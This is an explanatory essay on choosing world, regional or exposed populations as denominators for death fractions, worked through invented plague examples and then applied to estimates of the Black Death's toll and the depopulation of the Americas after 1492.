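# World, regional or exposed population: choosing the denominator for death fractions

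## What can a death toll be a fraction of?

A death fraction is the number of deaths from an event divided by the number of people in a stated population, over a stated period. Historians, epidemiologists and forecasters use death fractions to compare events that differ greatly in size and date, since a million deaths is 20% of a country of five million but 0.1% of a country of a billion. Common choices for the population are everyone in the world, everyone in the region the event struck, or only the people the hazard could have killed. Different choices can give very different fractions that are all correct. For example, the Black Death, the fourteenth-century plague pandemic, killed a far larger share of Europe than of the world.

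The same death toll can be a very different fraction depending on the population it is divided by. Nielsen (2013), in *Impacts of demographic catastrophes*, puts the dead of the famine that began in Bengal in 1769 at 10 million, which was about 30% of Bengal's population and 1.2% of the world's. Dividing by a population can also change the answer to a historical question. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) looked for a fall in the deadliness of war between 1816 and 2007. Raw counts of battle deaths gave little evidence of a fall, but after adjustment for population, the decades since the Second World War looked less deadly.

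### Three denominators

In an invented example, the world has 400 million people and a plague breaks out in a region of 80 million. Mountains keep it out of some valleys, so it reaches communities with a total of 60 million people, all within the region. Over three years, 30 million of them die.

| Denominator | People | Death fraction | What the fraction measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 400 million | 7.5% | how much of humanity died |
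| Regional | 80 million | 37.5% | how hard the event hit that society |
| Exposed | 60 million | 50% | how lethal the hazard was to the people it reached |

The *world denominator* is everyone alive when the event began. It suits questions about humanity as a whole and comparisons across centuries in which the world population changed enormously. Some researchers use it without reporting a percentage. For example, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 events (mostly wars) since AD 1, rescales old casualties to today's world population. This keeps the world fraction the same, so in a world of 8 billion, the invented plague's 30 million deaths become 600 million.

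The *regional denominator* is everyone living in a named area, whether or not the hazard reached them. The 20 million people in the untouched valleys belong in it because they are part of the society that has to bury the dead, bring in the harvest and maintain some form of government. Leaving them out would make that society look worse off than it was.

The *exposed denominator* is the people the hazard could have killed, wherever they lived. Epidemiologists have long used a similar concept, the "population at risk". *Measures of Risk*, a training lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, illustrates it with ovarian cancer, for which the denominator should exclude men and, ideally, women whose ovaries have been removed. Census data make it easy to exclude men, but there are no good figures for women without ovaries, so field epidemiologists usually don't exclude them.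 The exposed population for a medieval plague or a war is even harder to define, and its boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

### Two identities

The world fraction is an average of regional fractions. Divide the world into regions that together contain everyone once, and write N for the world population, Nᵢ for the population of region i and Dᵢ for the deaths there. The regional fraction is fᵢ = Dᵢ / Nᵢ, so Dᵢ = Nᵢ × fᵢ. Adding up the deaths and dividing by N gives

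world fraction = Σ (Nᵢ / N) × fᵢ

The world death fraction is the average of the regional fractions, weighted by each region's share of world population. In the invented case, the stricken region holds 20% of the world's people and lost 37.5% of them, and the other 80% lost nobody, so the world fraction is 0.2 × 37.5% + 0.8 × 0% = 7.5%. A plain average of 37.5% and 0% would give 18.75%, 2.5 times the correct figure, because it gives the 80 million people in the stricken region the same weight as the 320 million elsewhere.

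If the plague had instead crossed the border, and 6 million of the 30 million deaths had happened outside the region, the region's fraction would fall to 24 / 80 = 30% and the rest of the world's would rise to 6 / 320, or about 1.9%. The weighted average would still be 7.5%, because moving deaths across a border changes the regional fractions but not the world fraction.

The other identity comes from a different division of the world, into people the hazard could have killed and people it could not. Write E for the exposed population and D for all the deaths. Then

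world fraction = D / N = (E / N) × (D / E) = r × q

Here r is the *reach*, the exposed population as a share of the world population, and q is the *fraction killed within reach*. This is the same weighted average with only two groups, exposed and unexposed, and the unexposed group has a death fraction of zero by definition. For the invented plague, r is 60 / 400 = 15% and q is 50%, so the plague kills 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% of the world population.

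Since q cannot be more than 1, the world fraction cannot exceed r. If the plague had killed everyone it reached, it would have killed 15% of the world. Conversely, an event that killed 7.5% of humanity must have reached at least 7.5% of humanity.

Very different hazards can therefore produce the same small world fraction. A hazard that reaches 5% of the world's population and kills all of them has the same world fraction as one that reaches everybody and kills 5%. Nielsen's survey lists catastrophes with at least a million deaths from AD 2 to about 1900. In 84% of them the toll was under 5% of the world's population, and in 48% it was under 1%. Nielsen wanted to know whether such events bent the growth curve of the human population, and the world fraction is the right measure for that. For several events Nielsen used the highest available tolls, to give the opposite view, that catastrophes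 did bend the curve, its best chance. The percentages are not evidence that the hazards were mild where they struck, as the famine in Bengal shows.

The three fractions get closer together as a plague reaches more people. In the table below, the plague always kills half of the people it reaches. The region consists of those people plus 20 million neighbours the plague doesn't reach, until the plague reaches everyone.

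| Exposed | Reach (r) | World fraction | Regional fraction | Exposed fraction (q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 15% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 200 million | 50% | 25% | 45.5% | 50% |
| 360 million | 90% | 45% | 47.4% | 50% |
| 400 million | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A region that contains everyone exposed is at least as large as the exposed population and at most as large as the world, so its death fraction lies between theirs. If q is the fraction of exposed people who die and r is the share of the world's population that is exposed, the exposed and world fractions differ by q × (1 − r), which shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. The exposed fraction is 1/r times the world fraction, or nearly seven times for the original plague and only about 1.1 times when r is 90%. The choice of denominator therefore matters most for hazards that stay local. Even when the whole world is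 exposed, though, a single region's death fraction can be much higher or lower than the world's.

Holding q at 50% is a simplification, because q is an average over people with very different risks, and a hazard may kill a larger or smaller share of the people it reaches later. CDC's figures on ordinary mortality illustrate how much the mix of people can matter. In 2002 Florida's death rate was 1,005.7 per 100,000 and Alaska's was 472.2. Yet Alaska had the higher death rate in seven of thirteen age groups; its overall rate was lower because its population was much younger. Adjusting both states to the same mix of ages gives rates of 787.8 for Florida and 794.1 for Alaska. The adjusted rate is again a weighted average, with a common set of weights in place of each state's own.

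### Case fatality and yearly rates

People often confuse the fraction killed within reach, q, with *case fatality*, which is deaths divided by the people who caught the disease. Suppose 40 million of the 60 million exposed people in the invented region caught the plague. Case fatality is then 30 / 40 = 75%, while q is still 30 / 60 = 50%, because its denominator includes the 20 million exposed people who escaped infection. q equals the share of exposed people who fall ill multiplied by case fatality, here 2/3 × 3/4.

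For a rare disease they can differ by a factor of thousands. The textbook *Gordis Epidemiology* has a population of 100,000 in which 20 people have a disease and 18 of them die within the year. Mortality is 0.018% and case fatality is 90%. (A box in the same chapter prints the first figure as 0.18%, a slipped decimal.)

The opposite error is to read a population fraction as a case fatality rate, and a well-known example is the 1918 influenza pandemic. Our World in Data's *Mortality Risk of COVID-19* (2020) explains that one estimate, 50 million deaths, is 2.7% of the world's population at the time, and that writers often report this 2.7% as the case fatality rate. The true rate must have been higher, because the virus did not infect everyone.

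Case fatality also depends on the choice of denominator. WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) separates the *case fatality ratio*, deaths among confirmed cases, from the *infection fatality ratio*, deaths among everyone infected. In an example from Our World in Data, 10 deaths among 100 diagnosed people give a case fatality ratio of 10%, but if 500 people actually had the disease, the risk to an infected person is 2%. More testing alone can lower the case fatality ratio. Neither ratio applies to a war, a famine or an earthquake, which have no "cases" in this sense, whereas deaths per person exposed can describe all of them.

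A yearly rate also depends on how long the deaths took. The invented plague killed 7.5% of the world in three years, an average of 2.5% a year. If the same deaths had taken thirty years, the total would still be 7.5%, but the yearly rate would be 0.25%. In Nielsen's survey, the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, killed 12.5% of the world in two years, and the Mongol conquests killed 11.3% in thirty-five. The totals are close, but the yearly rates are 6.23% and 0.32%, a nearly twentyfold difference. Both tolls are rough, and the plague's more so. Nielsen assigned 25 million deaths to two years to find the largest possible impact, although other accounts spread them over half a century.

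People die every year, so a small yearly death fraction needs to be compared with normal mortality. In 2003, an ordinary year, about 0.83% of the US population died, by the CDC's count. Many studies therefore count *excess deaths*, those above the number expected without the event. *Coupling between death spikes and birth troughs* (2018) counts 80,000 excess deaths in Finland in 1868, in a population of 1.7 million, or 47 per 1,000.

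Long events cause another difficulty. CDC defines a proportion as a part divided by the whole that contains it, so everyone in the numerator must also be in the denominator. Nielsen's list assigns the Red Eyebrows Revolt in China 29 million deaths over 87 years, a total of 11.5% of the world's population. Many of the dead must have been born after the revolt began. The 11.5% is still usable as a measure of size, but it is not the chance that a person alive in AD 2 would die in the revolt.

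### The matching rule

That last case breaks the rule that the numerator and denominator of a death fraction must cover the same people, place and period. Suppose a chemical leak kills 500 people one night in a town of 10,000 residents, and 200 of the dead were among 2,000 night-shift workers who live elsewhere. Dividing 500 by 10,000 gives 5%, which is not the death fraction of any group, because the numerator includes commuters and the denominator does not. The death fraction is 300 / 10,000, or 3%, for residents and 500 / 12,000, or about 4.2%, for everyone in town that night. If another 100 residents die of lung damage over the following year, the residents' one-year death fraction is 4%. Updating the 4.2% to cover the same year would also require tracing the commuters who went home.

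Epidemiologists routinely require the cases or deaths in the numerator to come from the population in the denominator. *Measures of occurrence of disease and other health-related events*, a textbook chapter from the WHO's cancer research agency, IARC, explains that a town's disease count should include residents diagnosed in hospitals elsewhere and exclude visitors. *Gordis Epidemiology* applies the same rule to age, so a death rate for children under ten divides deaths in that age group by the number of children in it.

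The deaths in a published figure are not always part of its denominator. The United States reported 15,075 new cases of tuberculosis in 2002 and 802 deaths from it, or 5.3 deaths per 100 new cases. CDC calls this a *death-to-case ratio* rather than a proportion, because many of the 802 had presumably caught the disease years earlier and are not among the 15,075.

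## What share of the world, of Europe and of the places it reached did the Black Death kill?

The Black Death spread through Europe, the Middle East and North Africa between 1346 and 1353. Estimates of the share of Europeans it killed range from about a quarter to 60% or more. Two estimates of the share of the world's population it killed are both near 10%, but both include an allowance for deaths in Asia, where records are almost absent. The same figures imply that it killed between 25% and 56% of people in the places it certainly reached.

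### Europe

The traditional estimate is one third. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal research project from 2017, found this to be the most common view in the literature, within a credible range of 25% to 60%. Philip Ziegler, whose history of the Black Death first appeared in 1969, wrote that the one-third figure "can never be proved" but could not be wildly wrong. Fabiano quotes that verdict in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, a research note for the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*, and uses one third as his working figure.

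The Norwegian historian Ole Benedictow thinks one third is far too low. In *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), a chapter of his history of the pandemic, he describes the older fractions as "taken out of thin air". He first collected about 190 local studies of mortality, all European, and the collection has since grown to about 300. He now regards his estimate of 60% as cautious.

Few of those studies start from a count of the dead. Benedictow explains in *The Black Death*, a *History Today* article, that most of the sources are tax and manorial registers, which list the heads of households who owed tax to a town or rent to a lord. Historians can compare lists from before and after the plague to work out what share of the householders disappeared. Most householders on these lists were better-off adult men. Benedictow thinks they died at lower rates than women, children and the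 poor, so he raises the estimate twice. He first adds 2.5 to 3 percentage points, because registers that cover rich and poor alike put mortality among the poor 5 to 6 points higher, and the poor were about half the population. He then allows for deaths in households whose head survived. Two censuses by Tuscan city states show the average household shrinking from 4.5 people to 4 in the countryside and from 4 to 3.5 in towns, and he reports similar changes from England to Norway.

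A hypothetical manor shows how much these corrections matter. Suppose 45% of the registered householders vanish from the list. Adding 3 points for the poor gives 48%, so 52 of every 100 households remain. If the average household also shrinks from 4.5 people to 4, the population of those 100 households falls from 450 to 208, a loss of about 54%. Nine of those 54 points come from assumptions about people who were not in the register.

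The corrections point in a sensible direction, but the registers also have a weakness that pushes estimates the other way, because tenants who moved disappear from a rent roll just as those who died do. Dattani points out in *Measuring the Black Death* that many survivors migrated, took over empty houses or inherited property, so the size of a typical household after the plague is also uncertain. Comparing populations before and after the plague also counts deaths from other causes in between.

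Historians can reach different death rates even from a good source. In 1350 the Tuscan commune of San Gimignano listed all its inhabitants aged seven and over for a compulsory salt tax. The previous tax list dated from 1332. From these lists, the historian John Aberth estimates that 52% of the population died, and Benedictow estimates 60%. Both have to assume that the population was roughly stable for the sixteen years before the plague arrived, and guess how many families hid a servant or understated a child's age.

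English church records give an even wider spread. Several dioceses noted when a parish priest was replaced, and the replacements suggest mortality of 40% to 73%. Some of the replaced priests had resigned or fled, while other priests and their successors died before a clerk recorded the change. Priests were also unrepresentative of the population, since they were older than average and visited the sick, but ate better than most of their parishioners.

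Benedictow extends local death rates to the whole continent by multiplying 60% by a European population of 80 million. This gives 48 million deaths, usually rounded to 50 million. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) also gives about 50 million, or 50–60% of Europe's population, combining his estimate with Aberth's 51–58%. Fifty million deaths are 62.5% of 80 million people but 50% of 100 million. Historians have no census for either population figure and extrapolate both from a few well-recorded places.

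In 2019 the economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama calculated an average of 38.75%, much lower than Benedictow's figure. They used data on more than a hundred European cities, which the statistician George Christakos and colleagues had compiled in 2005. The two decimal places come from the averaging, and the city figures are much rougher. The average also has a different denominator, because it covers only Western Europe.

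It is also an average of city data, and historians disagree about which way that biases it. Benedictow argues that plague killed a higher proportion of people in the countryside because it depended on rats and their fleas rather than on crowds, in which case city data understate the toll. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, suspect that medieval towns lost a higher proportion because they were crowded, dirty and already full of disease. The question matters because 75% to 95% of the people in every European region lived in the countryside.

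Izdebski and colleagues used pollen as evidence that didn't depend on written records. Pollen settles in lakes and wetlands every year, so a dated sediment core records what grew nearby. They gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries, grouped the sites into 21 historical regions, and compared the century before the Black Death with the century after it. Medieval farming needed many workers, so if half the people in a region had died, cereal pollen should have fallen, and pollen from the shrubs and trees that colonise abandoned fields should have risen.

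They first tried the method on two places where other evidence already existed. Cereal pollen fell in Sweden, where earlier research had found that farming contracted in the southern uplands after the plague, and rose in Poland, which had an economic boom in the fourteenth century. Both trends agreed with the countries' payments of Peter's pence, a tax paid to the pope.

Cereal pollen rose significantly in some regions of Europe and fell significantly in others. Young woodland spread over old fields in central Italy and central France. In southwest Germany cultivation declined while herding, which needs less labour, increased. Other regions showed little or no sign of a disaster. With a shorter comparison of 50 years on each side, the direction of change in cereals stayed the same in 20 of 21 regions, and with 25 years it stayed the same in 16 of 19.

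The pollen results are strong evidence against a uniform death rate, but weaker evidence about how many people died in any one region. Izdebski and colleagues do not convert pollen into percentages, and the area of ploughland is only loosely linked to the number of people. According to Benedictow, population growth in the previous centuries had pushed Europeans to clear forests and settle mountainsides wherever anyone could scrape a living. A region with more workers than its fields needed could have lost many people and still sown nearly as much grain. The periods studied after 1350 also include later plagues, so a fall in cereals can't be attributed to the Black Death alone. That makes the regions with no fall more striking, since their farming held up through the later outbreaks as well.

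There is little genetic evidence so far that the spared regions had a milder strain, though it remains possible. The introduction to *Phylogeography of the second plague pandemic*, an ancient-DNA study, reports identical plague genomes from southern France, Barcelona, London and Oslo, which suggests that one strain spread quickly across the continent. Izdebski and colleagues attribute the regional differences in mortality to local conditions, including climate, ecology and the economy.

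Benedictow finds a "remarkable similarity" in mortality from Spain to England, and thinks that Iceland and Finland are the only regions certain to have escaped the plague. His critics answer that the similarity reflects where the records are. Most of the data come from present-day Italy, England, Spain, France and Germany, the more urban parts of Europe. Historians have used them to estimate mortality in places such as Bohemia, which has no direct evidence, and Hungary and Scotland, where the evidence is a few vague sentences.

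If the well-documented half of Europe's population lost 60% and the other half lost 20%, Europe lost 40%, and all of Benedictow's local studies could still be correct. On present evidence, the places with good records seem likely to have lost well over a third of their people, but a 60% loss for the whole continent depends on an assumption about the other places that the pollen evidence contradicts. Benedictow himself says that only England has a demographically sound national rate, and that rate covers only the countryside.

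The range has stayed wide in recent writing. *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London*, a 2025 paper, repeats an estimate from earlier research that the plague killed 30–60% of "affected populations" in England. "Affected populations" is closer to an exposed denominator than to a regional one. Applying the range to all of England means assuming that the plague reached every village.

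### Two estimates for the world

Our World in Data gives no world toll for the Black Death because, it says, comprehensive estimates are not available. Muehlhauser and Fabiano each estimated one from regional figures. Muehlhauser added up the lowest plausible figures for each region, then the highest. The numbers below are in millions.

| Region | People (low) | Deaths (low) | People (high) | Deaths (high) |
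| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 75 | 18.75 (25%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Egypt | 4.2 | 1.05 (25%) | 8 | 2.64 (33%) |
| Syria | 1.2 | 0.40 (33%) | 1.2 | 0.40 (33%) |
| Rest of Middle East and North Africa | 2 | 0.66 (33%) | 6 | 1.98 (33%) |
| Asia | not counted | almost none | not stated | 15 |
| Total | 82.4 | 20.9 | 95.2 without Asia | 68.0 |

These inputs vary widely in quality. Those for Egypt and Syria come from Michael Dols, who calls the scale of Egypt's losses "far from certain" in his 1977 history of the plague in the Middle East. For Syria, he applied a medieval estimate of one third to a modern guess at the population. The 2 million and 6 million people for the rest of the Middle East and North Africa are Muehlhauser's own round numbers, as are the 15 million deaths in Asia, for which he says there is no direct evidence.

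He then took the geometric mean of the two totals, which is the square root of their product:

√(20.9 million × 68.0 million) ≈ 37.7 million

Muehlhauser's estimate of 37.7 million deaths is the geometric mean of his low and high totals, so it differs from each by the same factor, about 1.8. The geometric mean suits a quantity known only to within some factor. An ordinary average would have given 44.4 million. Muehlhauser puts 37.7 million at about 9.7% of the world's population, which implies a population of about 388 million. On that base, his low total is 5.4% and his high total is 17.5%.

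Fabiano calculated deaths directly as shares of the world population. A death toll of one third in Europe equalled 5.5% of the world's people. Dols estimated that a third of Syria and Egypt died, and Fabiano assumed the same for all of the Middle East and North Africa, which added 1.5%. For Asia, he assumed that the plague struck only China and killed people at half Europe's rate, which added 3% and brought the total to 10% of the world population.

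The agreement between 9.7% and 10% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fabiano knew and cited Muehlhauser's result and the two totals include different deaths. Without the 15 million Asian deaths, Muehlhauser's high total falls to 53 million and his geometric mean to about 33 million, or 8.6% of the world's population. Without China, Fabiano's total is 7%. If Fabiano had used Benedictow's 60% for Europe and changed nothing else, he would have reached about 14%.

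### Reach and the fraction killed within it

Muehlhauser did not split his world fraction into reach and the fraction killed within reach, but his table contains the numbers for the split if everyone in a stricken region counts as exposed. Leaving Asia out, it comes to this:

| | Exposed | Reach (r) | Fraction killed within reach (q) | World fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low total | 82.4 million | 21% | 25% | 5.4% |
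| High total without Asia | 95.2 million | 25% | 56% | 13.7% |

The number of people living in the plague's path hardly changes between the two rows, while the fraction of them killed more than doubles. Nearly all the uncertainty about deaths in Europe and its neighbours therefore comes from how deadly the plague was.

Counting everyone in the region as exposed understates a little how deadly the plague was in the places it reached. If a fifth of Europe's 75 million people lived in districts the plague never entered, the exposed population in the low case falls to 67.4 million and the fraction of it killed rises from 25% to 31%. The world fraction stays at 5.4%.

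Adding Asia makes it much less certain how much of humanity the plague reached and what share of those people it killed. Muehlhauser gives 15 million Asian deaths but no figure for the population exposed. If a third of the exposed Asians died, 45 million were exposed, and the plague reached 36% of humanity and killed 49% of the people it reached. If a tenth died, 150 million were exposed, and the plague reached 63% of humanity and killed 28% of the people it reached. Either way, it killed 17.5% of the world's population.

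Fabiano's figures allow the death toll to be compared with and without China. His percentages imply that Europe held about 16.5% of the world's people, the Middle East and North Africa 4.5%, and China 18%. If China is excluded, the plague reached 21% of humanity and killed a third of those people. If China is included, it reached 39% and killed about 26% of them. Including China therefore raises the share of the world's population killed but lowers the share of the exposed population killed.

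### Did the plague strike China, India and sub-Saharan Africa?

The world fraction depends more on Asia than on the long argument about Europe. With Fabiano's population shares, moving Europe's death rate all the way from 25% to 60% changes the world fraction by about 6 points. Asia had more than half of the world's population, and a death rate of one in three across half of humanity would add about 17 points. Even a rate of one in ten would add 5, nearly as much as the loss of a third of Europe. China alone makes a large difference:

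| Assumption about China | World fraction if Europe lost 33% | World fraction if Europe lost 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plague did not strike | 7% | 11.4% |
| It killed one person in six | 10% | 14.4% |
| It killed one person in three | 13% | 17.4% |

The historian William McNeill made the best-known case for a Chinese catastrophe in 1976, when he argued that the Mongols picked up plague from wild rodents in the Himalayan region and spread it across their empire. A terrible epidemic in the northern Chinese province of Hebei in 1331 fits this account, though nobody has shown that it was plague. A reference work by George Kohn gives a toll of 25 million Chinese, Indians and other Asians in the fifteen years before 1347, but Muehlhauser found no source for the number. Citing a 2011 article by the historian George Sussman, he concluded that claims of large death tolls in Asia are speculation.

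Fabiano cites the same article for the scarcity of records but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The consensus is that the plague originated in Asia, so he thinks it likely that Asia was hit hard, and he objects that Muehlhauser's low total assumes no deaths there. They disagree about what the lack of records implies. In Hungary or Scotland, a lack of documents is weak evidence about deaths, because few people kept the kind of registers historians use. Imperial China had a large literate bureaucracy, so the loss of a sixth of its people to a single disease should have left a clearer trace than the loss of a Scottish village. But China also had rebellions and floods in the mid-fourteenth century, and officials who recorded mass death may not have identified plague as the cause.

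The geography has become clearer since both men wrote. *The source of the Black Death in fourteenth-century central Eurasia* reports on ancient DNA from seven people in two cemeteries near Lake Issyk-Kul, in present-day Kyrgyzstan, where tombstones from 1338 and 1339 give "pestilence" as the cause of death. The researchers found *Yersinia pestis* in the remains, and the reconstructed strain is the common ancestor of a burst of new lineages that scientists associate with the start of the pandemic. Related strains still live in rodents in the surrounding Tian Shan mountains, which suggests that the ancestral strain arose locally.

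This complicates Benedictow's account, which puts the beginning in the spring of 1346 on the steppe between the Caspian Sea and southern Russia. The steppe outbreak is still the first documented in written sources, but an ancestral strain was killing people far to the east about eight years earlier. The route from the Black Sea is fairly settled. *14th century Yersinia pestis genomes support emergence of pestis secunda within Europe*, a 2023 paper, traces it through Constantinople to the Sicilian port of Messina in 1347.

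The finding confirms that the plague killed people in Asia before it reached Europe. It also places the source in the middle of the continent, which weakens the inference that China must have suffered because the disease began there. Seven skeletons from two cemeteries are not enough to estimate a death rate for central Asia, let alone for China or India. Muehlhauser dates the Black Death from 1345 to 1353, so including Asian deaths from the 1330s, such as those at Issyk-Kul, would mean starting the event earlier and using the world population at that earlier date as the denominator.

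China and India could have suffered badly in the Black Death, since the plague pandemic that began in the late nineteenth century killed about 12.5 million people in India within a few decades. Izdebski and colleagues use the same pandemic to argue for caution, because it killed far less than half the population even in the worst-hit countries. Dattani notes a common reply, that fewer rats and better living conditions would have made modern plague less deadly than medieval plague.

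Neither world estimate includes sub-Saharan Africa. Archaeologists and historians have recently begun to argue that the plague reached it too. The best known of them, the historian Monica Green, draws on the family tree of the plague bacterium as well as on written sources. This is more plausible than it seemed a generation ago, but it doesn't establish how many people died, and neither Muehlhauser nor Fabiano had a death toll for the region to add.

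The Black Death killed about 7% of the world's population if we count only deaths in documented places and assume that it killed one third of Europeans. Estimates from 5% to 14% are defensible. The familiar 10% requires either a higher death rate in Europe or several million deaths in Asia that nobody has yet found in the records.

### Where "200 million" comes from

The most widely repeated toll for the Black Death is far higher than any of these. Wikipedia's article gave 75 to 200 million deaths when Muehlhauser checked it in March 2017, and it cited three news stories, none of which named a source. One attributed 200 million deaths to the fourteenth century in a sentence that also cited the World Health Organization (WHO). He could find no such estimate on the WHO's website, which gave 50 million.

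He then searched the academic literature, where many papers on plague use the 200 million figure. Nearly all of those he checked make clear that it combines deaths from several pandemics, usually three, centuries apart. Some cite a source, and every citation he could trace led back to a May 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas by the photojournalist Nicole Duplaix. She wrote of "three pandemics, killing more than 200 million people" and gave no source or calculation. She suggested that the plagues that struck European cities between 1347 and 1771 killed perhaps 50 million people in all.

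The first of the three pandemics began in 541, and the third lasted into the twentieth century. Dividing their combined death toll by the population of the 1340s breaks the matching rule because, if the toll is even roughly right, most of the people included in it were not alive when the Black Death began.

To list candidates for the deadliest natural disaster, Fabiano divided the highest toll that Wikipedia gave for each event by the world population of the time. The result for the Black Death was 44%, which matches a toll of 200 million in a world of about 455 million people. He used such figures only as rough upper bounds and calls this one "nearly impossible".

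The plague could not have killed 200 million people. Even on Muehlhauser's higher population figures, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa together had 95 million inhabitants, less than half that number. At his highest plausible death rates, 53 million of them died. The plague would then have had to kill another 147 million, or about 41%, of the remaining 360 million people in the world, a group that includes the inhabitants of the Americas and Australia, whom it could not reach.

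## How large were the colonial-era epidemics when the starting population is uncertain?

The Indigenous population of the Americas collapsed in the century after Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases from across the Atlantic caused much of the death toll, alongside war, slavery and hunger. Three recent reconstructions put the loss at 65%, 76% and 90% of the population, or between about 6% and 11% of the world population. But nobody counted the population before the epidemics arrived, and published totals for 1492 run from about 8 million to 112 million. Historians of the Americas argue mainly about this starting population, whereas historians of the Black Death in Europe argue mainly about the death rate.

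### How 119 estimates became 60.5 million

In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain a dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide that Antarctic ice cores record around 1610. They suspected that forest had regrown on the fields of people who had died, so they needed to know how many people there had been. They collected 129 published estimates from 82 studies. Ten covered the whole hemisphere, and they built their own total from the other 119, which covered seven regions.

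Scholars have estimated the starting populations from the sizes of armies, numbers of baptisms, tribute payments and the remains of houses, each of which has to be converted into a number of people. To use tribute payments, they must decide how much an average household paid, how many people lived in it and what share of the population paid nothing. Scholars who distrusted these conversions often relied on colonial censuses, which are more reliable but counted only survivors. The first full census of Mexico dates from 1568, almost fifty years after the Spanish landed.

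The table gives the spread that Koch and colleagues found, in millions of people.

| Region | Lowest | Highest | Where estimates cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caribbean (extremes are for Hispaniola alone) | 0.06 | 8 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Mexico | under 3 | over 52 | about 20 |
| Central America | 0.8 | 13.5 | 4.75–6 |
| Inca territory | 4.1 | 43.8 | about 20 |
| Amazonia | 1 | 20 | 8–20 in recent studies |
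| United States and Canada | 0.9 | 18 | 2.8–5.7 in recent studies |
| Rest of the Americas | 1.2 | 3.1 | no clear cluster |

Adding up the columns gives about 11 million people if every low estimate is right and about 158 million if every high one is.

Koch and colleagues combined the estimates without trying to judge which studies were better. They added every estimate for one part of a country to every estimate for its other parts, then did the same for the countries in each region, and finally for the seven regions. This produced 2 × 10²⁸ possible totals for the hemisphere. The median is 60.5 million, and the middle half (the *interquartile range*) lies between 44.8 and 78.2 million. When they drew combinations at random instead, they got 64.1 million.

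The method can give a total higher than the sum of the regions' middle estimates. Suppose scholars put one region at 1, 2 or 6 million people and another at 3, 4 or 20 million. The nine possible sums are 4, 5, 5, 6, 9, 10, 21, 22 and 26 million. Their median is 9 million, but the middle estimates, 2 and 4 million, add up to only 6 million. High outliers pull the result upwards, and population estimates have more room for outliers above than below because they cannot be less than zero. This effect may be modest in the real data. The midpoints of the clusters in the table, with about 2 million for the rest of the Americas, add up to 66 million, which is close to the published median.

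I'd worry more about the width of the range, or rather its narrowness.

 

Cross-combination treats a low figure for Mexico as equally likely to go with a low or a high figure for Amazonia, and Koch and colleagues count this as a strength of their method. Yet the same scholars supply the extremes in several regions. Ángel Rosenblat, who rejected the early tribute records, gives the lowest or nearly the lowest estimates for Mexico, Central America and Amazonia. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns gives the highest for Mexico, Central America and North America. If Rosenblat was right about the records, he was probably right in several regions at once, and the true total could be well below 44.8 million. If Dobyns was right, it could be far above 78.2 million.

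Some of the high estimates also assume a death rate. Where early records were missing, Dobyns multiplied the population at its lowest point by a *depopulation ratio*, the number of people before contact for each person left, which he borrowed from better-documented parts of Mexico. Multiplying Central America's 1650 low of about 540,000 people by 20 and by 25 gives the range he proposed, 10.8 to 13.5 million. A ratio of 20 to 1 is a 95% loss by definition, so those figures are not evidence that 95% of Central Americans died. *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* makes a similar point about the Andes, where estimates for 1520 run from 2.2 million to 37.5 million and the depopulation ratio depends on which one is used.

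### The 90% loss

There is much less evidence about how many people were left. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates for the first half of the seventeenth century, and none for Amazonia. These were too few to combine, so they used 6 million, the median of the published totals for the whole hemisphere in 1600. Subtracting that from their starting estimate of 60.5 million gives 54.5 million deaths, or 90% of the population. The ends of the interquartile range for the starting population give losses of 87% and 92%.

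The more familiar figure of 56 million comes from the paper's highlights and from a popular article about it by Koch and colleagues. But the paper's central figures give 54.5 million, which its conclusion rounds to 55 million. The difference hardly matters given the uncertainty range of roughly 39 to 72 million.

The 54.5 million is the difference between the populations of 1492 and 1600, so calling it "deaths" is a shortcut. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 even without the epidemics. The difference leaves out people who were born after 1492 and died in an epidemic, if other births replaced them. It also includes people who were never born because hunger and social breakdown lowered the birth rate. Excess deaths could therefore be higher or lower than 54.5 million.

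Two other reconstructions, one by Pongratz and colleagues and the other a database called HYDE 3.1, start from about 41 million people. Climate researchers have used both to model past land use. The two are not independent, because both starting figures derive from a 1967 literature review. The table compares them with three versions of the newer estimate and with Dobyns's total of 112 million. Populations are in millions, and the losses and fractions are calculated from them.

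| Reconstruction | Americas, about 1500 | Americas, 1600 | Loss | Regional fraction | World fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pongratz and colleagues | 41.1 | 14.2 | 26.9 | 65% | 5.8% |
| HYDE 3.1 | 41.2 | 9.7 | 31.5 | 76% | 6.8% |
| Koch and colleagues, lower quartile | 44.8 | 6 | 38.8 | 87% | 8.4% |
| Koch and colleagues, median | 60.5 | 6 | 54.5 | 90% | 11.4% |
| Koch and colleagues, upper quartile | 78.2 | 6 | 72.2 | 92% | 14.5% |
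| Dobyns's population, 6 million left | 112 | 6 | 106 | 95% | 20% |

When the loss is this severe, the starting population has little effect on the regional fraction. Raising it from 44.8 to 78.2 million adds less than six percentage points, because 6 million survivors are a small share of either number, but it increases the world fraction by nearly three quarters. The regional fraction depends more on the number of survivors. The estimates from Pongratz and colleagues and from HYDE 3.1 start with almost the same population, but their regional fractions differ by 11 points because their population estimates for 1600 differ. With 6 million survivors, both would show a loss of 85%.

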